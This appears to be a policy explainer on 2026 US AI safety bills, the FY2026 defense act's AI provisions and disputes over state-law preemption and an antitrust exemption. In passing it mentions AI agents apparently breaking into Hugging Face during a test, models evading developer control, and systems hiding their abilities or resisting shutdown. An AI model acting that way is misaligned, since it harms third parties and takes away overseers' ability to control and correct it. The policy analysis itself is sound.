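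*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within days. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of what was apparently the same draft. It would require AI companies to take reasonable precautions (a duty of care), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), ARI, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and asked for more than advocates had in June: binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits that cover internal use, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

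### Anthropic's draft

In October the news outlet Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic's representatives had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the draft, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws.

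Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it had openly promoted the same proposals since June. Much of the draft was already in the July FRONTIER Act, including the 50-person and billion-dollar thresholds, the 72-hour deadline and auditors paid by the companies. But the draft was narrower in places. FRONTIER also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as acts such as extortion and theft that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight.

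There are two serious objections to the draft. It would override some state laws, which the September letter had ruled out. Also, an evaluator that depends on a handful of AI companies for its income has a reason to avoid upsetting them, even if no single payment depends on a good result. FRONTIER has the same problem, though it bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other and requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report annually on the auditors' independence. Having a public agency do the testing would avoid the conflict, but the agency would have to hire the experts.

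### Three bills in December

By early December the bills had become stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compared three of them. The first was FRONTIER, which Trahan had revised. Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor, although Trahan said they were still talking. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the second, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, according to a news release distributed by Targeted News Service. He had written in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas he had heard. The third was the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors published an outline on November 19 and a full discussion draft on December 2.

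All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, with details from the July FRONTIER text labeled as such. A dash marks a point their comparison does not cover.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
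| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Does release need approval? | No, but the government can block a dangerous model | Yes, for advanced models | No general license, but testing comes first and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Binding federal safety standards | None | Approval is a condition of release | Yes, set by the government |
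| Liability | Fines in the July text, up to $10 million a day | — | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Limits on capability growth | None | None | CAISI may require them |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Sponsors | Trahan (D); no Republican | Schiff (D); no Republican | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) |
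| Start | In the July text, frameworks and audits due after one year | — | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

The row on state laws shows how far the debate had moved. In June, Republican support for a federal bill came with preemption of state laws. Six months later, the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor did not preempt them. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Critics had used almost the same phrase in reverse against the June draft. Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican, praised the bill for leaving room for "Utah and other states" to write their own safeguards.

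MONITOR and SAFE would both let officials stop a model before its release. Under MONITOR, a developer would need government approval. Under SAFE, it would have to meet the standards, and the Secretary could still block the release. If the regulator were slow or short of staff, MONITOR would probably be the bigger obstacle, because the developer would have to wait for an answer before releasing its model.

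SAFE's liability rule would probably help with cases like the July break-in. Under the draft, OpenAI could be liable for the damage to Hugging Face, a third party, even though OpenAI presumably did not intend its agents to attack it. This would give companies a financial reason to contain their models properly, even where no government standard specifies how.

### Limiting how fast AI improves

The SAFE draft is the first of these bills to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The worry is that this could speed up until the people in charge no longer understood what they were building or had time to test it. The draft would let CAISI require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to its development of frontier models, and to maintain specified levels of meaningful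 human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on capabilities would target what people fear, but a developer usually learns how capable a model is only after training it. A company could break such a limit by accident, and it would have a reason to choose tests that understated its progress. Inputs are easier to control in advance. CAISI might, for example, bar a company from using more than three times as much computing for its next model as for its last, or cap the number of AI agents doing research without supervision. But a cap on computing would do little to limit gains from better algorithms, which an automated research team might find.

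Whether the power is a good idea depends mostly on whether testers could use the extra time to catch up and on what foreign developers would do meanwhile. Testers probably could catch up if they had enough staff and access. Some delay would be acceptable if Chinese laboratories were well behind, but if one were close and under no similar limit, slowing American companies might put a less careful developer in front. The draft leaves these judgments to CAISI, which may set limits but does not have to, so an administration that regarded the danger as imaginary could leave the power unused.

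The delay is a bigger problem, because the SAFE AI Act is meant to keep AI progress from outpacing oversight but could easily take effect after that progress has happened. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would start 18 months later, in July 2028. Eighteen months before the draft's release was June 2025, when Hawley and Blumenthal had not yet introduced even S. 2938.

There is a reason for the wait, though, since CAISI would need time to hire evaluators and write standards, and some of the science is missing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's published blueprint for federal rules and objected that its severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. Much of what the SAFE draft requires also relies on such methods. The Secretary's emergency power would start almost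 at once and cover part of the gap. But without evaluators inside the companies, the Secretary might not learn of a danger until a company admitted it, an employee reported it or something went wrong.

Congress could improve on this by staggering the start dates. It could require incident reports and access for evaluators within a few months, since neither depends on finished standards, and leave the standards until later.

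### Why nothing has passed

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lack of time does not fully explain this, since majority leaders did schedule a bill on how much utilities charge data centers for new power, which the House passed on September 16.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that FRONTIER was still in committee in early September. The House had referred it to Energy and Commerce and also to Science. The wider June draft would also have amended the criminal fraud statutes, which fall under the Judiciary Committee, and the law on notice of mass layoffs, which falls under Education and Workforce. Dropping those parts made the bill easier to move, but the chairs of its two committees could still hold it up. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on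 AI* noted that of the four members who joined Obernolte and Trahan in June, only Houchin and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, sat on Energy and Commerce. None of the SAFE draft's three sponsors sits on that committee.

Senators backed rival bills instead of working to improve a single one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three in mid-September. Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted to ban superintelligence, and Hawley had S. 2938. Senators said none of the three was advancing. The draft that Reuters described was a fourth effort, and it was not among the serious bills that Hashim and colleagues counted in December. Each proposal drew public attention, but Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee had no single text with a majority behind it.

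Members also disagreed about substance. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement among lawmakers on what to do, even as pressure on them grew. The hardest question was whether to preempt state laws. Obernolte wanted a federal bill in order to preempt them, and safety groups disliked that part of his bill most. Trahan's revised bill keeps stronger state laws, which is probably the main reason Obernolte has not signed on to it. A bill without preemption loses many Republicans and companies that want one national rule, while a bill with it loses many Democrats and AI safety groups. Maloy's support for SAFE shows that some Republicans will accept a bill without preemption, but she is the only one who has signed on so far.

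Some AI companies have supported federal rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered Congress proposals, and in early December OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people in control of AI. Schiff said he was glad that the largest companies were "clamoring for regulation". Their support is useful but limited to a particular kind of regulation. Anthropic's draft would have set a high bar for blocking a model and overridden some state laws, and a company that favors such a bill may still lobby against a licensing system.

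The White House was a further obstacle. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an administration focused on winning the AI race with China and removing regulation it considered burdensome. The administration sent Congress its own recommendations for a national framework in March 2026. Its reviews of new models were officially voluntary, though Hashim and colleagues think they amounted to licensing in practice. It also set a deadline of December 31 for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. Republican leaders had little reason to force a vote on a bill the president had not asked for, particularly when his officials could already do some of the same things without it.

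The SAFE draft and MONITOR appeared about a month before this Congress ends, too late to have much chance of passing in it. They are mainly starting proposals for the next Congress. Democrats take control in January 2027 and will then hold the committee chairs and set the schedule. Trahan has argued in Transformer that her party cannot wait until the 2028 election to deliver AI safeguards. A Democratic majority could easily give these bills the hearings and votes they did not get in 2026.

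The bills would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and two-thirds of both chambers if Trump vetoed them, so their sponsors need many more Republicans like Maloy. Moran, who cosponsored the kill switch bill, has tried to persuade his colleagues that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

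## What did the fiscal 2026 defense act require on advanced AI?

None of the testing bills had become law by early December 2026, but a proposal to prepare the Pentagon for AGI had done so a year earlier as part of the defense act. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced it on July 31, 2025 as S. 2604, which would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" of senior defense officials. The bill never left the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to GovInfo (2025), the government's online document archive. Its only cosponsor, Arizona Democrat Mark Kelly, signed on in November. Four weeks later, on December 18, President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act, and section 1535 created almost the same committee under another name.

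The act's other main sections on advanced AI cover how the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies assess, secure and experiment with the models they use. Of these, only section 1513, on security, would lead to binding rules for AI companies, and only for those with defense contracts.

### From S. 2604 to section 1535

The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its defense bill on July 15, according to the Congressional Research Service. Rounds's bill came two weeks later, so it either repeated a provision already in the defense bill or supplied text for senators to add on the floor. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, quotes a definition of AGI from an earlier version of the defense bill, and the same words appear in Rounds's bill, *S. 2604* (U.S. Congress, 2025). In December the House approved the negotiated final text 312 to 112 and the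 Senate approved it 77 to 20.

The table compares Rounds's bill with the enacted section. The text of that section is in AGORA's database of AI laws, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

| | S. 2604, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
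| Definition of AGI | AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Policy on systems beyond today's | Not required | Must cover evaluation, adoption, governance and risk |
| Strategy | For adopting AGI | For adopting, governing and overseeing advanced or general-purpose AI |
| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical, to keep people making decisions and prevent misuse |
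| Human override | Not mentioned | Must assess people's ability to override AI |
| Resources | Includes purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Broad needs for money, people and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least once every three months |
| Dates | Set up by April 1, 2026; report by January 31, 2027; end on December 31, 2027 | The same |

Some of these changes may have been made in the autumn rather than during the final negotiation. But the definition of AGI was probably removed late, since it was in one version of the defense bill and missing from the last.

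Rounds's bill treated AGI mainly as something for the Pentagon to acquire. Its financing tools included purchase commitments, which are promises to buy a product that may not exist yet and could have helped a company raise the money to build one. The enacted section leaves out these tools and adds provisions on risk mitigation, oversight and human override, shifting the focus, at least on paper, from adopting AGI to deciding how far to trust it.

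Dropping the definition keeps the Pentagon from putting off planning by arguing that no system yet counts as AGI, but it also leaves officials with no agreed way to tell when one does. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses a definition from IBM, under which AGI can match or exceed people at any task. Rounds's bill required only most tasks. A system that outperformed people at nearly all tasks but did very badly at a few would therefore be AGI under the bill's definition but not under IBM's.

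Under the wording that replaced the definition, the new policy must cover systems "more advanced than any existing" ones. Taken literally, this means the policy stops applying to a model as soon as someone builds it. The strategy would still apply because it covers "advanced or general purpose" AI, but the committee would have to update its policy often to keep it useful.

### Who sits on the committee, and what must they do?

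The law puts 13 officials on the committee. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together. The others are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau; the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence; the comptroller; and the chief digital and AI officer. The defense secretary chooses further representatives from the military departments, the Pentagon's innovation centers and elsewhere in the department.

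These officials can influence budgets. However, the law doesn't name any of the commanders who would use AI in the field, or the under secretary for policy, one of the officials who must normally approve an autonomous weapon before its development. The secretary of defense could add them. Outside scientists have no guaranteed seat either.

Four of the committee's tasks concern advanced AI and AGI:

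- It must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than today's, including AGI, and for reducing their risks.
- It must forecast how AI could develop into AGI over several time horizons, looking at frontier models, AI agents, brain-inspired computing, new chip designs and the infrastructure that all this would need.
- It must analyze how putting advanced AI into the Pentagon's networks would affect technology, doctrine, training, resources and future commanders.
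- It must develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing this AI, with guardrails, resource needs and measurable goals.

The committee's other two tasks are to assess the direction adversaries might take with AI, including any attempt to build AGI, and to develop ways to defend against their use of AI. The law names no country, but Basumallik and colleagues think China is the likely focus.

The strategy is the part of the act that comes closest to addressing loss of control. It must assess how AI would affect commanders' oversight of their missions, including whether people could override the AI "through technical, policy, or other operational controls". This provision does not require anyone to install such overrides. The guardrails must preserve human decision-making only "to the extent practical", and the danger they must prevent is misuse. The section does not direct the committee to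 consider systems that hide their abilities or resist being turned off, though the general duty to write a policy on risk is broad enough for members to include them.

The deputy secretary must send the committee's findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and must publish the unclassified part. Basumallik and colleagues estimate that the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due. The section provides no dedicated staff or budget, so any staff time must come from offices with other work.

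### How will the Pentagon assess its own models?

Section 1533 covers models the Pentagon already uses or is considering buying. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the chief digital and AI officer leads a team from across the department that must develop one standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements, documentation of how developers built the models, and compliance with ethical principles. It must also let the Pentagon use other federal agencies' assessments, which could save it from repeating CAISI's tests.

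The law sets these dates:

- June 1, 2026, to establish the team;
- January 1, 2027, to choose "functional leads", the offices responsible for AI in particular areas of the department's work;
- June 1, 2027, to finish the framework;
- January 1, 2028, to finish assessing every major AI system;
- December 31, 2030, for the team to end, after the secretary has chosen an office to take over its duties.

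The secretary must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps. This is better than the rule for the steering committee, which doesn't have to give Congress anything before its report, because the defense committees should notice a missed briefing if the team falls behind.

Basumallik and colleagues worry that the schedule is too slow. The framework is due about a year and a half after the act became law, while developers release new frontier models many times a year. In June 2026 Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes to bring in the most advanced models quickly. The Pentagon could therefore start buying new models faster months before it has a standard way to assess them. A model it started using in January 2026 could go two years without an assessment under the framework, and by then the department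 might have replaced it.

The section doesn't set a passing score. Basumallik and colleagues find this partly understandable, since standards written into a statute go out of date and are hard to change, but they think Congress could have given more guidance on vague terms such as "use case-based risk". The section also requires no action after a bad result, which is a larger weakness. The Pentagon may keep using a model that does badly in its assessment, just as a developer could release one under S. 2938. One stated purpose of the framework is to enable the "rapid development or procurement" of AI, which gives the team a reason to keep assessments short.

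### A powerful model with 40 users

The duty to assess covers only a "major artificial intelligence system", which must meet three conditions. First, it must be part of, or materially affect, an information system that the government classes as high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm. Second, it must have at least 500 users in the department each year. Third, it must support military operations, training or planning, or else the department's ordinary functions, such as human resources.

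If 40 planners at a military headquarters used a frontier model on a classified network to plan cyber operations, the model would meet two of the conditions for counting as major, because it supports military planning and an enemy who compromised the network could do serious damage. But it would not meet the third condition, which requires 500 users, so the secretary would have no duty to assess it. A chatbot that helps 30,000 employees with personnel forms would count as major if it were connected to a sensitive records system.

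The 40-user model might still get some review. The team must write guidelines for evaluating any model the Pentagon considers using, and processes for approving particular uses. The department could also choose to apply the framework to small systems. If the same model powered the chatbot, the Pentagon would have to assess the chatbot, but testing how well it handles personnel forms would reveal little about the model's use in cyber operations.

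Counting users works badly for AI agents, though it is reasonable for software whose risk grows with the number of people who rely on it. A system that can do more alone needs fewer people, so a team of agents that replaced 600 analysts could have too few users to reach the threshold. Loss of control would also be hardest to notice in systems with few people watching them.

The definition also excludes systems that the Pentagon uses only for research, development, testing or evaluation and has not deployed for operations. This spares researchers from assessing every prototype, but it would also exempt a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Basumallik and colleagues think these exclusions may cover the department's most advanced AI work, and they suggest that Congress ask how the department will assess such systems. Congress could also broaden the definition of a major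 system, for instance to cover any system that can take seriously harmful actions without a person's approval, however few users it has. The department probably has few enough of these to assess them all.

### How much delay is better security worth?

Section 1513 requires a framework for securing AI that the Pentagon acquires against dangers such as insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework covers a model's weights, code, training data and the methods used to develop it. Protection must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, with priority for the most capable systems. The strictest requirements must be similar to those for national security systems, the government networks that handle intelligence and military command.

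The Pentagon must then require contractors to follow the resulting practices, by amending its procurement rules or taking similar action. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* predicts that the new requirements will also become part of the department's cybersecurity certification program. A company that sells a model to both the Pentagon and the public would probably have to protect every copy, because thieves could take the same weights from either service. But the section would not cover a laboratory's unreleased model until the Pentagon acquired it.

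The law requires the secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment against the security benefits before imposing requirements on contractors, but it sets no values for either. For example, a hypothetical rule might delay a model by three months and cut the chance of its theft from 10 percent to 4 percent. The rule would be worthwhile if a theft did more harm than 50 months of delay (3 divided by 0.06). Someone who thinks the stolen model would give China a lasting advantage would probably accept the rule, while someone who expects China to build an equally good model within a year would not.

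Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 gives reason to expect the Pentagon to favor speed, since it treats the risk of moving too slowly as greater than that of "imperfect alignment". Basumallik and colleagues take this as a preview of how he will do the weighing. Kraus is more optimistic about security, because Hegseth has also said that the department's idea of responsible AI includes using it securely. Both could be right, since a department worried about Chinese spies may readily approve protections that delay its work by a few days but refuse ones that delay it by a few months.

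The secretary had to give Congress a status update by June 16, 2026, 180 days after the act became law. Surprisingly, the section with the most direct effect on companies sets no deadline for finishing the framework or changing the procurement rules, although the framework must include its own timetable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* includes the section, and the group was right to welcome it, because security requirements in a contract are much easier to enforce than general advice.

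### Room to experiment

Section 1534 creates a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where people can try out AI without affecting the systems the military depends on. The task force must find out what the department's users need, match those needs with existing sandboxes, buy licenses in bulk and speed up security approvals. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025), it had to be set up by April 1, 2026, with a briefing to Congress due by August 1. It ends on January 1, 2030.

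The sandboxes are for beginners as well as experts, and their main aim is to get more of the department using AI. Basumallik and colleagues praise the attention to training but note that the section doesn't directly cover how a successful experiment would move into regular use. A sandbox can also make testing safer by keeping mistakes from spreading, but that depends on how well the department isolates it, and the section sets no technical standard for isolation.

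### What the intelligence agencies must do

Congress attached the intelligence agencies' yearly authorization law to the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) as Division F. That division includes sections on AI and bans DeepSeek from the agencies' systems. Kraus reports that the National Security Agency's AI Security Center will write the guidance under section 6601 on protecting advanced AI from foreign theft and sabotage. The guidance can help any developer, including one without a defense contract, but it doesn't bind companies as the contract rules under section 1513 would.

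Section 6602 requires officials to identify AI systems that other intelligence agencies could reuse with little change, and to write model contract terms that make agencies less dependent on a single supplier. The head of each agency must also track how well its AI performs, including whether it is safe, fair, lawful and trustworthy. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* gives the two intelligence committees' view that this tracking should include records of where the training data came from, continuing tests in real-world conditions, and stated conditions for retraining a system or taking it out of service. Stating those conditions is especially useful because it is easier to switch off a failing system if someone has already decided what counts as failure.

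Section 6603 calls for testing standards for common uses of publicly available models that the agencies run in classified environments. The standards cover many of the same qualities as section 6602. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, welcomed both sections because they put oversight of intelligence AI into law rather than leaving it to presidential policy alone. But he called them "threadbare" next to the Biden administration's 2024 guidance, which had specified risks for agencies to reduce and ways to reduce them, such as independent reviews and whistleblower protections. That guidance also gave agencies wide discretion to waive its safeguards, and Congress did nothing about this.

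Toh questions whether anyone will turn words like "safety" and "efficacy" in the new standards into specific requirements. An agency could test a translation model on a thousand intercepted messages and set a maximum rate of serious errors, or it could write that the model had performed effectively. Either might satisfy the law, but an analyst would need the test results to know whether to rely on the translation.

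### Do these mandates produce plans or paperwork?

The case for a steering committee is that Pentagon leaders have too little time for all their problems, so they can easily neglect a danger that may be years away for one already in the news. Basumallik and colleagues argue that section 1535, the steering committee provision, could be a "forcing function" because it gives senior officials a subject, a deadline and a report to put their names to. They point out that the department has used such committees before to speed up work on software and autonomous systems. The committee's members also control much of the money and staff that a serious plan would need.

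They also describe the opposite outcome. Busy principals could send subordinates who lack the authority to settle disagreements, and the subordinates could write a report that covers every item in the statute but postpones the difficult decisions. Congress could then say that it had acted on AGI. Section 1535 would not prevent this, because it only requires the committee to meet and to report on the listed subjects.

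The statement from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and its House counterpart describes an even more discouraging example. In the fiscal 2025 intelligence law, Congress required the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to set up a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine. A year later the group did not exist, and the intelligence agencies had not answered repeated questions from Congress about it. The committees then ordered the two officials to set it up within 30 days. Section 1535 is a little harder to ignore because it requires a public report, but the Pentagon did not have to announce that the committee existed and had not done so by the end of June 2026.

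The steering committee might not make the Pentagon more cautious, even if it works hard. Hegseth's strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with whatever slows AI down, and Kraus expects that the model assessments under section 1533 may focus less on safety than the text suggests. The committee could do the same, since its mandate covers adoption as well as risk. Its co-chairs could meet every requirement with a detailed plan for buying advanced AI quickly and a few pages on guardrails, which is not the kind of planning most safety advocates wanted.

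The mandates seem worth having, mainly because they cost little and give Congress specific things to ask about. They are unlikely to achieve much unless someone does ask. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth in March 2026 to request a staff briefing on the steering committee within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues think sustained interest from even one or a few members could keep the committee among the department's priorities. Banks suggested topics related to competition with China. Another member could ask about loss of control, such as which test results would lead the Pentagon to stop using a model and who would have the authority to stop it.

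The report is due four weeks after the new Congress convenes, early enough for both Armed Services Committees to use it in the fiscal 2028 bill. Congress could use that bill to extend the steering committee, give it staff, or turn its better recommendations into requirements. After the report is due, the steering committee must keep meeting for another 11 months but does not have to report to Congress again. To extend it without a gap, Congress would have to finish the bill before December 31, 2027, and the fiscal 2026 act became law with only 13 days left in the calendar year.

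## Why did preemption and an antitrust exemption fall out of the defense bills?

The defense bill is equally useful to people who want less AI regulation and people who want more. In late 2025, President Trump and House Republican leaders tried to use the fiscal 2026 bill to override state AI laws. In 2026, a bipartisan group tried to use the fiscal 2027 bill to let AI companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026.

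### The ten-year moratorium

In spring 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. That bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but Senate rules restrict such bills to budget matters. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium so that states would lose federal broadband money if they enforced their AI laws.

Some Republicans in Cruz's state, Texas, objected. Texas had an AI law due to take effect in 2026, and The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that state senator Angela Paxton, a Republican, called the provision "federal overreach". Americans for Responsible Innovation also lobbied against the provision, arguing that new problems would come up over ten years and that states should be able to respond.

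Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, including ones on child safety, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, objected that social media companies would call any child safety rule an undue burden (Senate Commerce Committee, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect Kids and Consumers*). Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise.

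On July 1, 2025, the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium had been the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, had supported it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once the moratorium was clearly going to fail. According to The Dispatch, he told reporters that month that it would "absolutely" come back.

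### The attempt to use the fiscal 2026 bill

Preemption came back in November, when Trump asked Congress on social media for a single federal standard and wrote "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise: No AI Moratorium in National Defense Authorization Act*). The White House and its allies were still pushing for preemption language in the defense bill on December 1, according to *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025).

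Both chambers had already passed their versions of the defense bill, and neither version preempted state AI laws. Party leaders would have had to persuade the negotiators to add preemption to the final text.

Supporters wanted different things. A Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2025) described a provision that would have halted state efforts to hold companies responsible for harm caused by AI. Some proposals would have replaced those efforts with a narrow set of federal standards.

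Several Republicans opposed the idea. Fox News named Josh Hawley, Blackburn and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as the senators who had worked together against the original moratorium and who welcomed the new attempt's failure. Hawley said he agreed that Congress should create one standard, and proposed starting with a ban on chatbots for minors. Mike Rogers of Alabama, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, also had doubts about putting a moratorium in his bill, according to The Daily Signal. Republican state officials also objected. Every Democratic senator had voted in July to remove the moratorium.

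On December 2, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that both sides were "kind of dug in". Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the same day that Republicans were looking for another place for the provision (Belanger 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). The negotiators' text came out a few days later without it.

Preemption probably fell out because it would have lost the bill too many votes. The Senate passed the final act with 77 votes. If 18 of those senators had refused to end debate because of preemption, the leaders would have fallen short of the 60 votes they needed. Nearly all Senate Democrats disliked the provision, and few Republicans who opposed the defense bill for other reasons would have switched sides to get it. By including it, the Armed Services leaders would have risked their own bill to settle a dispute that belonged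 to the commerce committees.

### What the December order could do

Trump responded by signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, a week before he signed the defense act. "There must be only One Rulebook", he wrote, according to a report from The Hill that the blog Spiegelstuff reposted.

The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. It asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look for ways to override state rules under existing federal law. It also directed White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress, an acknowledgment that the order alone could not override state AI laws.

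A president cannot repeal a state law or suspend it by order. The law stays in force unless Congress overrides it, a court strikes it down or an agency validly overrides it with powers Congress has already granted. The task force could sue, but it would have to persuade judges that a state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with federal law. One likely argument was that states were regulating commerce beyond their borders. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California pork law that mostly affected pigs raised in other states.

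The order's more immediate threat was to withhold money left over from the federal broadband program from states with too many AI rules. A draft had called for a plan to do this, and the signed version kept the idea, as far as federal law allowed. Broadband Breakfast put the leftover money at $21 billion, an average of $375 million for each of the 56 eligible states and territories. A state with a small budget might give up an AI law to protect its share. California would have less reason to, and any state could argue in court that Congress had never attached such a condition to the money.

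### One national rule or many state rules?

Supporters of preemption worried about competition with China, and according to a statement quoted in Semafor, the patchwork of state rules would be "virtually impossible for startups and entrepreneurs to navigate". There is a good argument for national rules on how companies develop models, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If California changes how a company trains its model, people in Ohio get the changed model too, even though they can't vote in California.

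The two state laws that matter most for frontier AI are less burdensome than this argument suggests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also bars retaliation against employees who warn about catastrophic dangers.

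New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order. The act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and creates a state office to oversee them. Neither law requires a company to get approval before releasing a model.

A company could satisfy both states' ordinary deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours. Most differences between the two laws are like this, so a large developer can usually comply with both by following the stricter rule. The burden would be much heavier if states began to require different tests or incompatible changes to the same model. A small company might struggle with the paperwork even now, but the frontier laws put their main duties on large companies.

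The best argument for keeping state laws in 2025 was that Congress had nothing comparable to offer. Lawmakers in all 50 states had introduced AI bills that year, The Dispatch reported, while no federal framework existed. A moratorium would have removed the duties in California's law without replacing them. A national rule with equally strong duties would be a reasonable trade, and supporters of preemption later began offering something in return. By June 2026 the White House was negotiating over a package that combined three years of preemption with online safety laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026).

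### What the antitrust exemption would have allowed

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on prices or to restrict what they sell. If several AI companies agreed to hold back dangerous models, a court might treat this as an illegal restriction on output, even if they did it for safety. A company can delay its own model without legal risk, but it may lose customers to a rival that does not wait.

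Rep. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, drafted an antitrust exemption for such cooperation in June 2026 (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). On July 13, Sens. Adam Schiff and Jim Banks filed a similar amendment to the Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill. The Congressional Record (2026) prints its text under *Senate Resolution 801* and shows that it was left pending, so senators could call it up later. On July 14, Democrats blocked debate on the whole bill.

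Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. The Senate had not debated the bill, so they presumably did this by getting the exemption into a text under negotiation rather than by winning a vote. The exemption later fell out of the bill, probably in part because senators could not add it on the floor while debate was blocked. On July 23 the sponsors introduced it as a separate bill.

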